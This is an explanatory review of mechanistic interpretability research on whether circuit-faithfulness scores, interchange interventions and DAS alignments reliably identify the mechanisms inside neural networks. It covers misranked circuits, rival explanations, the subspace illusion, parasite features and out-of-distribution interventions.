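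Better unsupervised features may close much of the gap. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) drops the SAE's assumption that a concept is a single direction throughout the activation space. Its method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), divides the space into regions and finds the main directions of variation within each one. It describes an activation by the centre of its region and its offset from that centre. The offset can capture finer distinctions among similar activations.

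They used MIB's masks to select from these features and took the other methods' scores from the benchmark. The best-layer scores for Gemma-2 2B were:

| Variable | SAE features | Neurons | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continent | 71.7 | 69.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| language | 58.9 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| country | 56.1 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| position of the answer | 64.9 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 92.0 |

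MFA beat SAE features on all four variables and slightly outscored DAS on the continent variable. In Llama, it came within two points of DAS on language and country but trailed by 21 points on answer position. The comparison with SAEs is somewhat uneven, because Shafran and colleagues fitted MFA to the benchmark's own training prompts, while MIB used general-purpose SAEs released by other researchers.

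The regions also help explain which variables are easy to find. With only the regions' centres, MFA's score stayed about the same on the three city attributes but fell from 80% to 39% on the answer's position. Cities on the same continent apparently have activations in the same parts of the space. The answer's position depends on smaller differences within a region, which a method that finds only broad clusters would miss.

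## Does a high faithfulness score mean the right circuit was found?

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches the full model when researchers replace everything outside the circuit. Researchers use it both to search for circuits and to choose among the results. If a worse circuit can score higher than a better one, a better search method may not help, because researchers could find the better circuit and then reject it. Geng and colleagues measured how often the worse circuit scores higher.

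### When the worse circuit scores higher

They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so neither could score better just by keeping more of the model. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, using the KL divergence between its output probabilities and the full model's. They then measured its behaviour on 100 other prompts as the share of its answers that matched the full model's, including the full model's mistakes. For date ranges, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a later year. They call a pair misranked if the circuit that scores better on behaviour scores worse on faithfulness.

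The circuits came from EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and subnetwork probing on edges (Edge-SP). Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task, on different samples of prompts. Three of the tasks used GPT-2 Small: indirect object identification (IOI), date ranges and acronyms. The fourth was completing Python documentation in a four-layer model. The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs for each kind of replacement used in computing faithfulness:

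| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

Other metrics did no better. Under resampling, the overall rate was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with a difference in probabilities.

Many of these errors were small. Under resampling, the worse circuit in a misranked pair typically matched the model 0.67 percentage points less often. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, this is a difference of two answers in 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by five points or more. EAP-IG's high error rate probably reflects how good its circuits were. On IOI they matched the model 98% of the time on average, which leaves little difference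 between any two of them. Zero ablation led to larger errors, with a difference of at least five points in 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs.

A more basic problem is that the behaviour test is also an ablation test. Geng and colleagues obtained a circuit's answers by resampling, which means replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. When faithfulness also uses resampling, the two scores differ only in their prompts and in whether they compare probabilities or answers. When faithfulness uses zero or mean ablation, part of the disagreement between the scores comes from the different ablation methods, and the experiment doesn't establish that resampling is the right one. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

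Networks with a known mechanism provide a partial check. The researchers took the known circuits from ten InterpBench networks and made altered copies by swapping some of their connections for others. In one network, zero ablation wrongly favoured the altered copy over the known circuit in 129 of 180 comparisons, while resampling did so in only two. The copies that zero ablation wrongly favoured matched the full model 61 percentage points less often than the known circuit on average, so the behaviour test also supports the known circuit and the error is in the zero-ablation score.

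### What the remaining components receive

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still compute normally, but replacing the components outside it changes the inputs to those inside. Suppose a network computes y = x · g, where g is 1 on every input. A circuit that keeps x and leaves out g always gives the right output under resampling, because g is also 1 on every other prompt. Zero ablation sets g to 0, so the circuit always outputs 0. Its score therefore depends on g, even though g carries no information about the input.

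To test this explanation, they chose 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts. They restored the full model's signals at some of the excluded connections, without changing either circuit. In 96 cases, at least one such restoration reversed the ranking and did so again on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring the excluded inputs of only about 5% of the eligible components was enough to reverse the ranking.

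This is good evidence that a circuit's surroundings can determine which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused all these errors, because Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 random restorations for each pair, and a similar search might also reverse some correct rankings. Restored signals can also give a circuit information that it would not compute by itself. The researchers therefore use restoration only to diagnose the problem, not as a better score.

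In an earlier paper, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined three published circuits, including the IOI circuit. They found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often changed the circuits' faithfulness scores significantly.

One such choice is whether to keep whole components or only particular connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same circuits both ways. One version kept only the edges that the search had selected, while the other kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The second version raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, but that accuracy includes the contribution of edges that the search had discarded.

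A circuit can also score well on faithfulness but badly on other requirements. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests of three requirements: whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Those that researchers had built into a network met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

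### Several circuits that all fit

More than one circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score. In the toy network y = min(1, a + b), if researchers set everything outside the circuit to 0, then a alone, b alone, and the two together all give the right output for both inputs. Resampling is a stricter test because it replaces the values outside the circuit with values from another input. If the circuit contains only a, and b takes its value from x = 1 when the real input is x = 0, then y is 1 instead of 0. Only the circuit with both components always passes this test.

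Stricter ablation doesn't always remove the rivals. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a network with two inputs and six components. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. The components compute

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0

and the network combines all six by XOR. Equal values cancel, so the output is x₂. The first component produces this output alone. The second and fourth also produce it together, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Neither circuit contains anything that a researcher could remove. Both also pass a resampling test if all the replacements come from the same other input, because the replaced components then cancel. But one circuit copies x₂, and the other calculates it from x₁.

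Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR. They searched in two ways. One way was to find every circuit that works alone, then list the logic gates that its neurons could represent. The other was to start with an algorithm and look for every place in the network where it fits:

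| What they counted in one XOR network | Number |
|---|---|
| circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| consistent readings of each circuit as logic gates, on average | 535.8 |
| combinations of a circuit and a reading | 45,543 |
| perfect placements of two candidate algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect placements, so the tests couldn't identify the algorithm or its location.

The larger counts come from lenient tests. A reading counts as consistent if a neuron's activations can be divided to match a logic gate, without changing the neuron and checking the result. Méloux and colleagues tested a circuit by deleting the rest of the network, which lets partial circuits pass, such as *a* alone in the toy network. The count of 159 is more troubling because it comes from interchange interventions, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. It covers only two algorithms, although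 the researchers list 56 that compute XOR within a similar depth.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of competing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

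Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This may be a reason to expect less ambiguity in language models, which have to use the same components for many tasks. But the ambiguity doesn't seem limited to logic gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

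### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Exhaustive searches are impossible in language models, but running a search method repeatedly on them also produces different circuits. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, each of the four methods found 30 different IOI circuits from 30 samples of prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite another study by Méloux's group, which found that gradient-based scores, the kind EAP-IG uses, vary widely between inputs. This variation looks less serious once the circuits are tested, because EAP-IG's 30 circuits on average behaved almost exactly like the model.

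Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated whether such differences reflect different computations. Their main task was copying, in which a model given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". They divided tokens into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a fifth set that mixed common and rare tokens. They then ran ACDC three times on each set in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

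The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and looked different, but this did not mean that the model copies rare words by a special mechanism. Edges that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped on the other bands. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also showed that the models could use internal representations from one band in another.

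A failure to find different mechanisms could just mean that the tests were too weak. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. Ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, and the same tests detected the difference. The tests on Pythia would still miss very small differences, and they didn't examine individual token positions or features inside a component.

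These results suggest that one practical way to handle varying circuits is to repeat the search and keep the edges that most runs select. They also make the toy counts less alarming, because a large count doesn't imply equally many mechanisms if many of the circuits share a core and differ only in dispensable edges. A stable core can still be incomplete, because if the search always keeps the same one of two redundant routes, repeating it will never reveal the other.

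*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether two networks run the same algorithm without first working out what it is. Sun and Toneva count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test for equivalence approximately, they create variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, then check whether a network's hidden activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score of 1 means that the two networks are indistinguishable by this test.

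Sun and Toneva tried their method on networks built to check whether a list is a permutation of the numbers from 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. The scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On IOI, pairs of models from the same family scored far higher than pairs of one GPT-2 and one Pythia model, which averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Sun and Toneva used the known IOI circuits to decide which components they could safely change.

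### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu want patching studies to say whether their claims are causal, name the strategy that supports them, and state their assumptions. For each assumption, a study should also say how to test or refute it and what would change if it were false. In their audit of 30 abstracts, between 19 and 26 presented a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately. The range is wide because the two coders often disagreed about borderline cases. The audit probably overstates the problem, because abstracts have little room for assumptions.

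Disclosing assumptions takes little effort and would make overclaiming easier to notice, but it doesn't determine which circuit is right. A paper on the small XOR network might assume that no other circuit computes XOR, which Méloux and colleagues refuted by searching for alternatives. Nobody can run that search on GPT-2 Small, so a paper could state the assumption honestly and still leave readers unsure whether it holds.

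### Statistical certificates

A score from a limited number of prompts may also be high by chance. For n independent tests with results between 0 and 1, a standard 95% margin of error is

√(ln(40) / 2n)

With 100 prompts, this margin is about 14 percentage points. Comparing two circuits on the same prompts can give a much smaller margin, but the formula suggests why differences of 0.67 points deserve little weight.

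The formula also assumes that researchers choose n in advance. If they instead check the score as results come in and stop when it looks good, a lucky result becomes more likely. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses intervals that remain valid however often researchers check. They first specify which inputs and interventions the claim covers, then run the procedure until the lower end of the interval passes a chosen threshold or the budget runs out.

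Asiaee tested five IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small, with 3 to 13 heads each, by restoring their clean activations in a corrupted run. Asiaee certified with 95% confidence that each circuit recovered at least 90% of the lost performance, using fewer than 120 tests per circuit. These certificates are useful, but a researcher can't use them to choose among five circuits that all pass. Asiaee accepts this limit and distinguishes estimating a score reliably from identifying the right causal structure.

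A certificate also applies only to the interventions that the researcher specified. In one layer of an image classifier, Asiaee removed the half of the hidden units whose activations varied least. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original 99% of the time. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%. A correct certificate for the 10% test could therefore mislead someone who assumed it also covered the 50% test.

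### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues replace sampling with proof. They connect a network and a candidate circuit to the same input, then use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a fixed tolerance of each other for every input in a region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image. Their search removes a component only if the software can prove that the remaining circuit still meets this condition.

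They compared this with an ordinary search that checks only sampled images. The table shows the percentage of circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. Circuit sizes are in neurons for the digits and in convolutional filters, which detect local patterns, for the other images:

| Images | Sampled search: held (%) | Size | Seconds | Proved search: held (%) | Size | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
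| small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5 | 16.5 | 0.23 | 100 | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2 | 12.6 | 0.31 | 100 | 15.8 | 612 |
| traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6 | 28.9 | 0.11 | 100 | 29.6 | 991 |
| runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5 | 5.8 | 0.01 | 100 | 6.8 | 180 |

The scores of 100% follow from the design, since the search accepts only circuits with that score. The low scores in the second column are more interesting, because those circuits had matched the network on the sampled images. Adding a few components usually made them match it everywhere in the region.

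The same software can also prove that a circuit works with every set of replacement activations that some input in a region could produce, so the result no longer depends on choosing zeros or means. Circuits found using either of those replacements passed this stricter test between 33% and 63% of the time.

Hadad and colleagues also prove when a search that removes components one at a time will find a truly minimal circuit. In their XOR example, such a search might stop at the circuit x₂, x₁, x₁, because removing any one component changes the output, even though removing both copies of x₁ doesn't. The search can't stop too early in this way if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Their proofs for inputs and replacements together guarantee that condition, provided that the network can produce any mixture of activations from different inputs in the region.

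The method doesn't solve the problem of rival circuits. The copy of x₂ and the pair that calculates it both reproduce the output for every input, and neither contains a smaller working circuit. Choosing the smaller one would select the copy, but its size isn't evidence that the network relies on it. The proofs are also far too slow for current language models. Hadad and colleagues tested only image networks, and the circuit searches on small photographs took about 50 minutes each.

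### Several true descriptions

Another reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss themselves, is that researchers don't need a unique explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation predicts what a network will do and helps people control it, it may not matter that other good explanations exist.

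This reply works well when the descriptions differ in level of detail. For example, the toy network can be correctly described as an OR of two copies of x or as a single variable that passes x on. Méloux and colleagues try to exclude such cases by fixing the level of detail and counting explanations as separate only if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

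Even then, some of the conflict comes from how people describe the results. In the toy network, component a can produce the output without b, and b can produce it without a. But calling component a the mechanism and concluding that b plays no part implies that setting a to 0 in the full network will change y from 1 to 0 when x = 1, and the experiment shows that it doesn't. Either component is enough to predict y, but stopping the network from outputting 1 requires knowing about both.

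## Can a network pass the causal abstraction test without running the algorithm?

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with one added neuron. The neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. The model can still pass tests for an algorithm that uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

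A hypothetical network that computes two numbers, d and s, shows how. The number d is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", but nothing later in the network uses it. The number s determines the verb, which is plural when s is above 0 and singular otherwise. Both subjects are singular, so s is −0.5 for each, and the model correctly continues with "is".

The false algorithm gives "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. To test it, take "the man", (−1, −0.5), as the base and "the woman", (1, −0.5), as the source. Swapping d alone does nothing because no later component reads it. Swapping s alone does nothing because both inputs have the same value. But distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns what to swap, can also choose a direction between the two, such as (1, 1). The source differs from the base by (2, 0), and the component of this difference along (1, 1)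 is (1, 1). The swap therefore gives

(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

Now s is above 0 and the verb is plural, as the algorithm predicts. Swapping from "the man" into "the woman" gives (0, −1.5) and a singular verb, which also matches. The network passes both tests even though it never uses gender.

Comparing the algorithm's output with the network's on an ordinary run would expose the mistake here, because the algorithm predicts "the woman are" and the network doesn't. But the same check can't show whether a network that adds correctly carries the 1. An algorithm that carries gives the right answer to every sum, so its output matches the network's either way.

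### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this problem an interpretability illusion. It involves a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but can't affect the output, and a dormant direction, which could affect the output but doesn't vary between the inputs tested. Patching along a mixture of the two uses the variation in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

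Their toy network turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

so y always equals x. The signal travels through h₃, while h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant. Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5. Swapping h₃ changes the output to 5. But swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0) turns the base vector (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

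MLP blocks have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, each block computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal from the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in the MLP block of layer 8. This block is between the S-Inhibition Heads, which write the signal, and the Name Mover Heads, which read it, but the original study of the circuit found no significant contribution from the block.

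For comparison, they also searched the residual stream just after this block, which has to carry the signal. The table shows how far each swap lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the intended result:

| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
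| the direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| only the part that later computation ignores | 0% | 13.9% |

Removing the ignored part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP block, although that part does nothing alone, but it made little difference in the residual stream. Every direction in the residual stream is visible to some later component, so the researchers defined the "read" part there as whatever the Name Mover Heads' queries can detect. The residual-stream direction was also similar to the one that most strongly shifts the Name Mover Heads' attention (cosine similarity 0.78). These results are good evidence that DAS found the real signal in the residual stream.

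Overfitting doesn't explain the result in the MLP block, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. The researchers could also find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

The illusion may also explain why editing a fact can work in layers where patching shows no sign of it. Makelov and colleagues showed that edits by ROME, which rewrites one MLP layer, are approximately equivalent to an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the ignored part of that direction, the intervention lost almost all of its effect. An edit can therefore create a new route to the answer in a layer that did not store the fact.

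### Are ignored directions a problem?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and these need not be orthogonal to the directions that don't affect later layers. A faithful representation can therefore overlap with directions that have no effect, so the overlap isn't evidence against it.

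They argue that even h₃ in the toy network fails the test. Part of the direction (0, 0, 1) lies in the ignored space. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation the swap then raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5.

This counterexample works only because the remaining vector is shorter than the original, which weakens the patch. Makelov and colleagues rescale that vector to unit length, and the swap then gives the full 5, so h₃ passes. But the illusory direction also passes, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden vector, and only that direction remains in both cases. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is a good one. Makelov and colleagues also accept that rotating the toy network's coordinates would make the illusory direction look like the faithful one. They reply that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix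 separate components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream.

The reply is more convincing about the experiments. The direction in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. When they ran DAS themselves, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block, so a researcher using IIA would have correctly chosen the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by pointing out that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the logit difference by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

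Wu and colleagues also object to an experiment that trained the direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, because many directions can make a model return the source's answer for one pair. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

Low IIA protects researchers from the illusion in this MLP block, but it doesn't protect them from a false alignment that scores highly.

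### Any algorithm, given a flexible enough map

DAS normally uses a rotation to re-express the hidden vector, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, without a restriction on this alignment map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that satisfies five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
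2. Every layer gives different inputs different hidden vectors.
3. At every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition almost certainly holds for newly initialised transformers if we ignore rounding error. The third may fail in theory, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice. None of the conditions requires the network to compute the algorithm's intermediate variables.

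The sum 17 + 25 illustrates why the result is possible. Because each input has its own hidden vector, a map can re-express the vector as two labels, one for the carry and one for the input:

17 + 25 → (carry 1, "17 + 25")

30 + 47 → (carry 0, "30 + 47")

Swapping the carry from the second sum into the first gives (carry 0, "17 + 25"). No real input produces this combination, so whoever builds the map can pair it with any unused hidden vector that makes the network output 32, the answer the algorithm predicts. The network then passes the test because the builder did the arithmetic when choosing the vector.

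The researchers tested the idea on IOI with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed variable recorded whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, and the map was an invertible neural network. IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so they violate the fifth condition and the theorem doesn't cover them. The two smallest models could also be aligned with the algorithm after training, although they never learned the task.

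In practice, researchers still have to find a map. On the small network that compares two pairs of objects, non-linear maps reached over 80% IIA even when the network's weights were random. But for an algorithm whose variable was the identity of the first object, IIA stayed around 50% with every type of map. The researchers suspect that a larger map would have succeeded.

### Restricting the map and changing the inputs

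One response is to allow only linear maps, on the assumption that networks represent variables as directions. The Pythia results give this some support. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, while the IIA of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task. A good linear fit therefore seems to reflect something that training produced.

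*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* acknowledges this intuition but doesn't formally justify it. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Evidence is also growing that networks represent some variables non-linearly, and a linear search could miss these. Researchers therefore have to choose between a restrictive map, which may miss a variable the network computes, and a flexible one, which may itself compute a variable that the network doesn't. Researchers who train probes faced the same trade-off and never agreed on a solution.

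Another response is to test the map on new inputs. A map built like the one for 17 + 25 is an extreme case of overfitting, since it needs a separate entry for every input. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. When the IOI test sentences used names absent from training, the non-linear map had low IIA.

This response fits the philosophical case for causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats a computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, which should answer questions about what would happen if things were different. By that standard, a map that works only for the names it was trained on explains very little, even if it scores highly on them.

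But neither response is enough. Linear maps can also fit false algorithms, and some of these fits work on new inputs.

### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as a false link between two directions. A discriminative direction separates the inputs into groups, for example by gender. A steering direction changes the output in a predictable way, for example by making the verb plural. A parasite feature uses the discriminative direction to push activations along the steering direction, although the network doesn't connect the two.

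The subspace illusion is a special case of a parasite feature, in which the network ignores the discriminative direction and the steering direction is dormant. Other parasite features can use directions that are active in other contexts. For example, a model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she" but not between "is" and "are", and it may use the steering direction whenever a subject is plural. Removing the ignored part of a direction, as in the MLP experiment, may therefore fail to expose a parasite feature.

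A rotation limits the size of this effect. In the two-number example, the source and base differ by 2 in d, and a swap along any single direction can raise s by at most 1. If s were −5 for singular subjects, no rotation could make the verb plural.

A general linear map has no such limit, because it can read along one direction and write along another. Suppose that it measures the difference in d and adds that amount times (1, 4). Swapping "the woman" into "the man" then gives

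(−1, −5) + 2 · (1, 4) = (1, 3)

and the verb is plural. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind always exists if the groups are far enough apart compared with the variation inside each group. Amplifying the difference between groups also amplifies the variation within them, which could otherwise push the output across the boundary by accident. They prove a similar result for rotations, but it requires a much wider separation between the groups.

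They then looked for parasite features in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotates the whole hidden vector and then applies a linear function to two coordinates, and the researchers swap one of the results. In Qwen2-1.5B, such a map could use a subject's gender to change the odds of a plural verb by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for an ordinary rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the ordinary rotation changed the odds by a factor of about 13, slightly more than the new map did, so ordinary DAS can find parasites too.

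No researcher would seriously propose that gender determines whether a verb is plural, so this example is harmless. The carry in two-digit addition is more worrying, because it is a plausible variable and *MIB* includes it in its benchmark. Rotations fit the carry poorly in Llama-3.1-8B, but with the more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues could steer the model's answers as the algorithm predicts.

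Three pieces of evidence suggest that this feature is a parasite, and the first is its geometry. The researchers moved activations to different points in the two-dimensional space the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by 10. When they did the same for real subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, the corresponding directions could be aligned, and singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

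They also trained the map to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and accuracy was at least 96.6% in every case. With a change of 3, removing the carry from 17 + 25 would turn 42 into 39, which no sensible method of addition would do. If a map can connect the carry to any of these changes, its success with 10 is weak evidence that the model makes that connection itself.

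Finally, removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered Llama's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy at 99.12% on average (±0.13 points). The feature may therefore matter slightly, but the model can nearly always add correctly without it.

Self-repair weakens this last piece of evidence, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, because other components may have made up for the loss. The experiment with other numbers is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on what happens after a component is removed. Neither result shows that Llama lacks a carry, since the model might represent it non-linearly or in a place the map didn't cover.

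A weakness of this definition is that it requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model, but Sutter and colleagues don't have a complete definition of independence. Knowledge of English is enough to judge whether gender and verb number are independent. For a carry, the researcher is still trying to find out whether the model connects the two directions.

### Activations the network never produces

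The swap in the first example gave (0, 0.5), but d is always −1 or 1 on real inputs, so the intervention put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that interventions often do this and examines when it matters.

Suppose a class of inputs produces activations inside a circle of radius r centred on the origin, including the edge points (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is r√2 from the centre. Enough swaps like this will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

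The same problem appeared in tests on real models. The tests measured the work needed to turn the distribution of natural activations into the distribution of altered ones. This distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations for all three methods tested: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS.

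Some of these departures are harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and the unusual part v satisfies Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and nothing later in the network changes. A departure can also be harmless if the network responds only to the sign of a value and the intervention leaves the sign alone.

Other departures activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In the paper's example, a network with three hidden units chooses class A if any unit is active. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or second unit but never the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B input leaves the first two units at 0 and raises the third to 0.5, so the answer changes to A as intended. The intervention appears to confirm the hypothesis, but it worked through a unit that plays no part in recognising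 class A.

An unusual state can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the same example, the altered activation gives the intended answer when a separate context value is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, the network switches to a third class, which it would normally choose only above 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this.

Whether a departure matters depends on the claim. If the next layer cancels the departure out, it doesn't affect a claim about that layer's output, but it does affect a claim about the individual products that the layer adds together.

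The researchers also tried to prevent departures by training the alignment map with a penalty on the difference between the patched vector and the average of natural vectors with the same variable values. In the Alpaca experiment with Boundless DAS, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, maps trained with the penalty alone worked better on unseen classes than maps trained only on the network's answers.

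Smaller departures don't guarantee a faithful result, however. In the linear version of the gender example, the swap produced the activation (1, 3), which a sentence about "the women" might produce naturally, but the route from gender to verb number is still false.

### Controls for a learned alignment

Running the search on a randomly initialised network shows how much of a score comes from the map. On IOI, non-linear maps scored 100% on untrained models, so the same score on a trained model is no evidence that it runs the algorithm. This control is less useful against parasite features, which may exploit directions that exist only after training. A closer control for these is to keep the trained network and fit the map to a rule that the network almost certainly doesn't follow. Sutter and colleagues did this with a rule in which the carry changes the answer by 3.

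Held-out inputs are needed to expose memorised alignments, such as the one that failed on new names. But they must differ from the training inputs in ways that can also reveal a false link. The carry map worked on sums outside its training set. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on Llama to make a review's topic (food or entertainment) determine whether the model called it positive or negative. The map still changed the odds by a factor of about 37 when both the nouns and the adjectives were new. Testing on new words couldn't reveal the false link, because the words still differed by topic and the model still had a direction for sentiment.

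Changing the context is a harder test, and it separated the alignments found in Alpaca from those found in its randomly initialised version. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* recommends testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far they move activations from their natural range.

Ablation tests whether the network needs the subspace, which a successful swap can't show. Ablating a subspace requires a control of the same size, as ablating a whole component does, and a small drop in performance may only mean that another part of the network compensated. Ablation doesn't help with an invented task such as choosing verbs by gender, because the model has no correct performance to lose.
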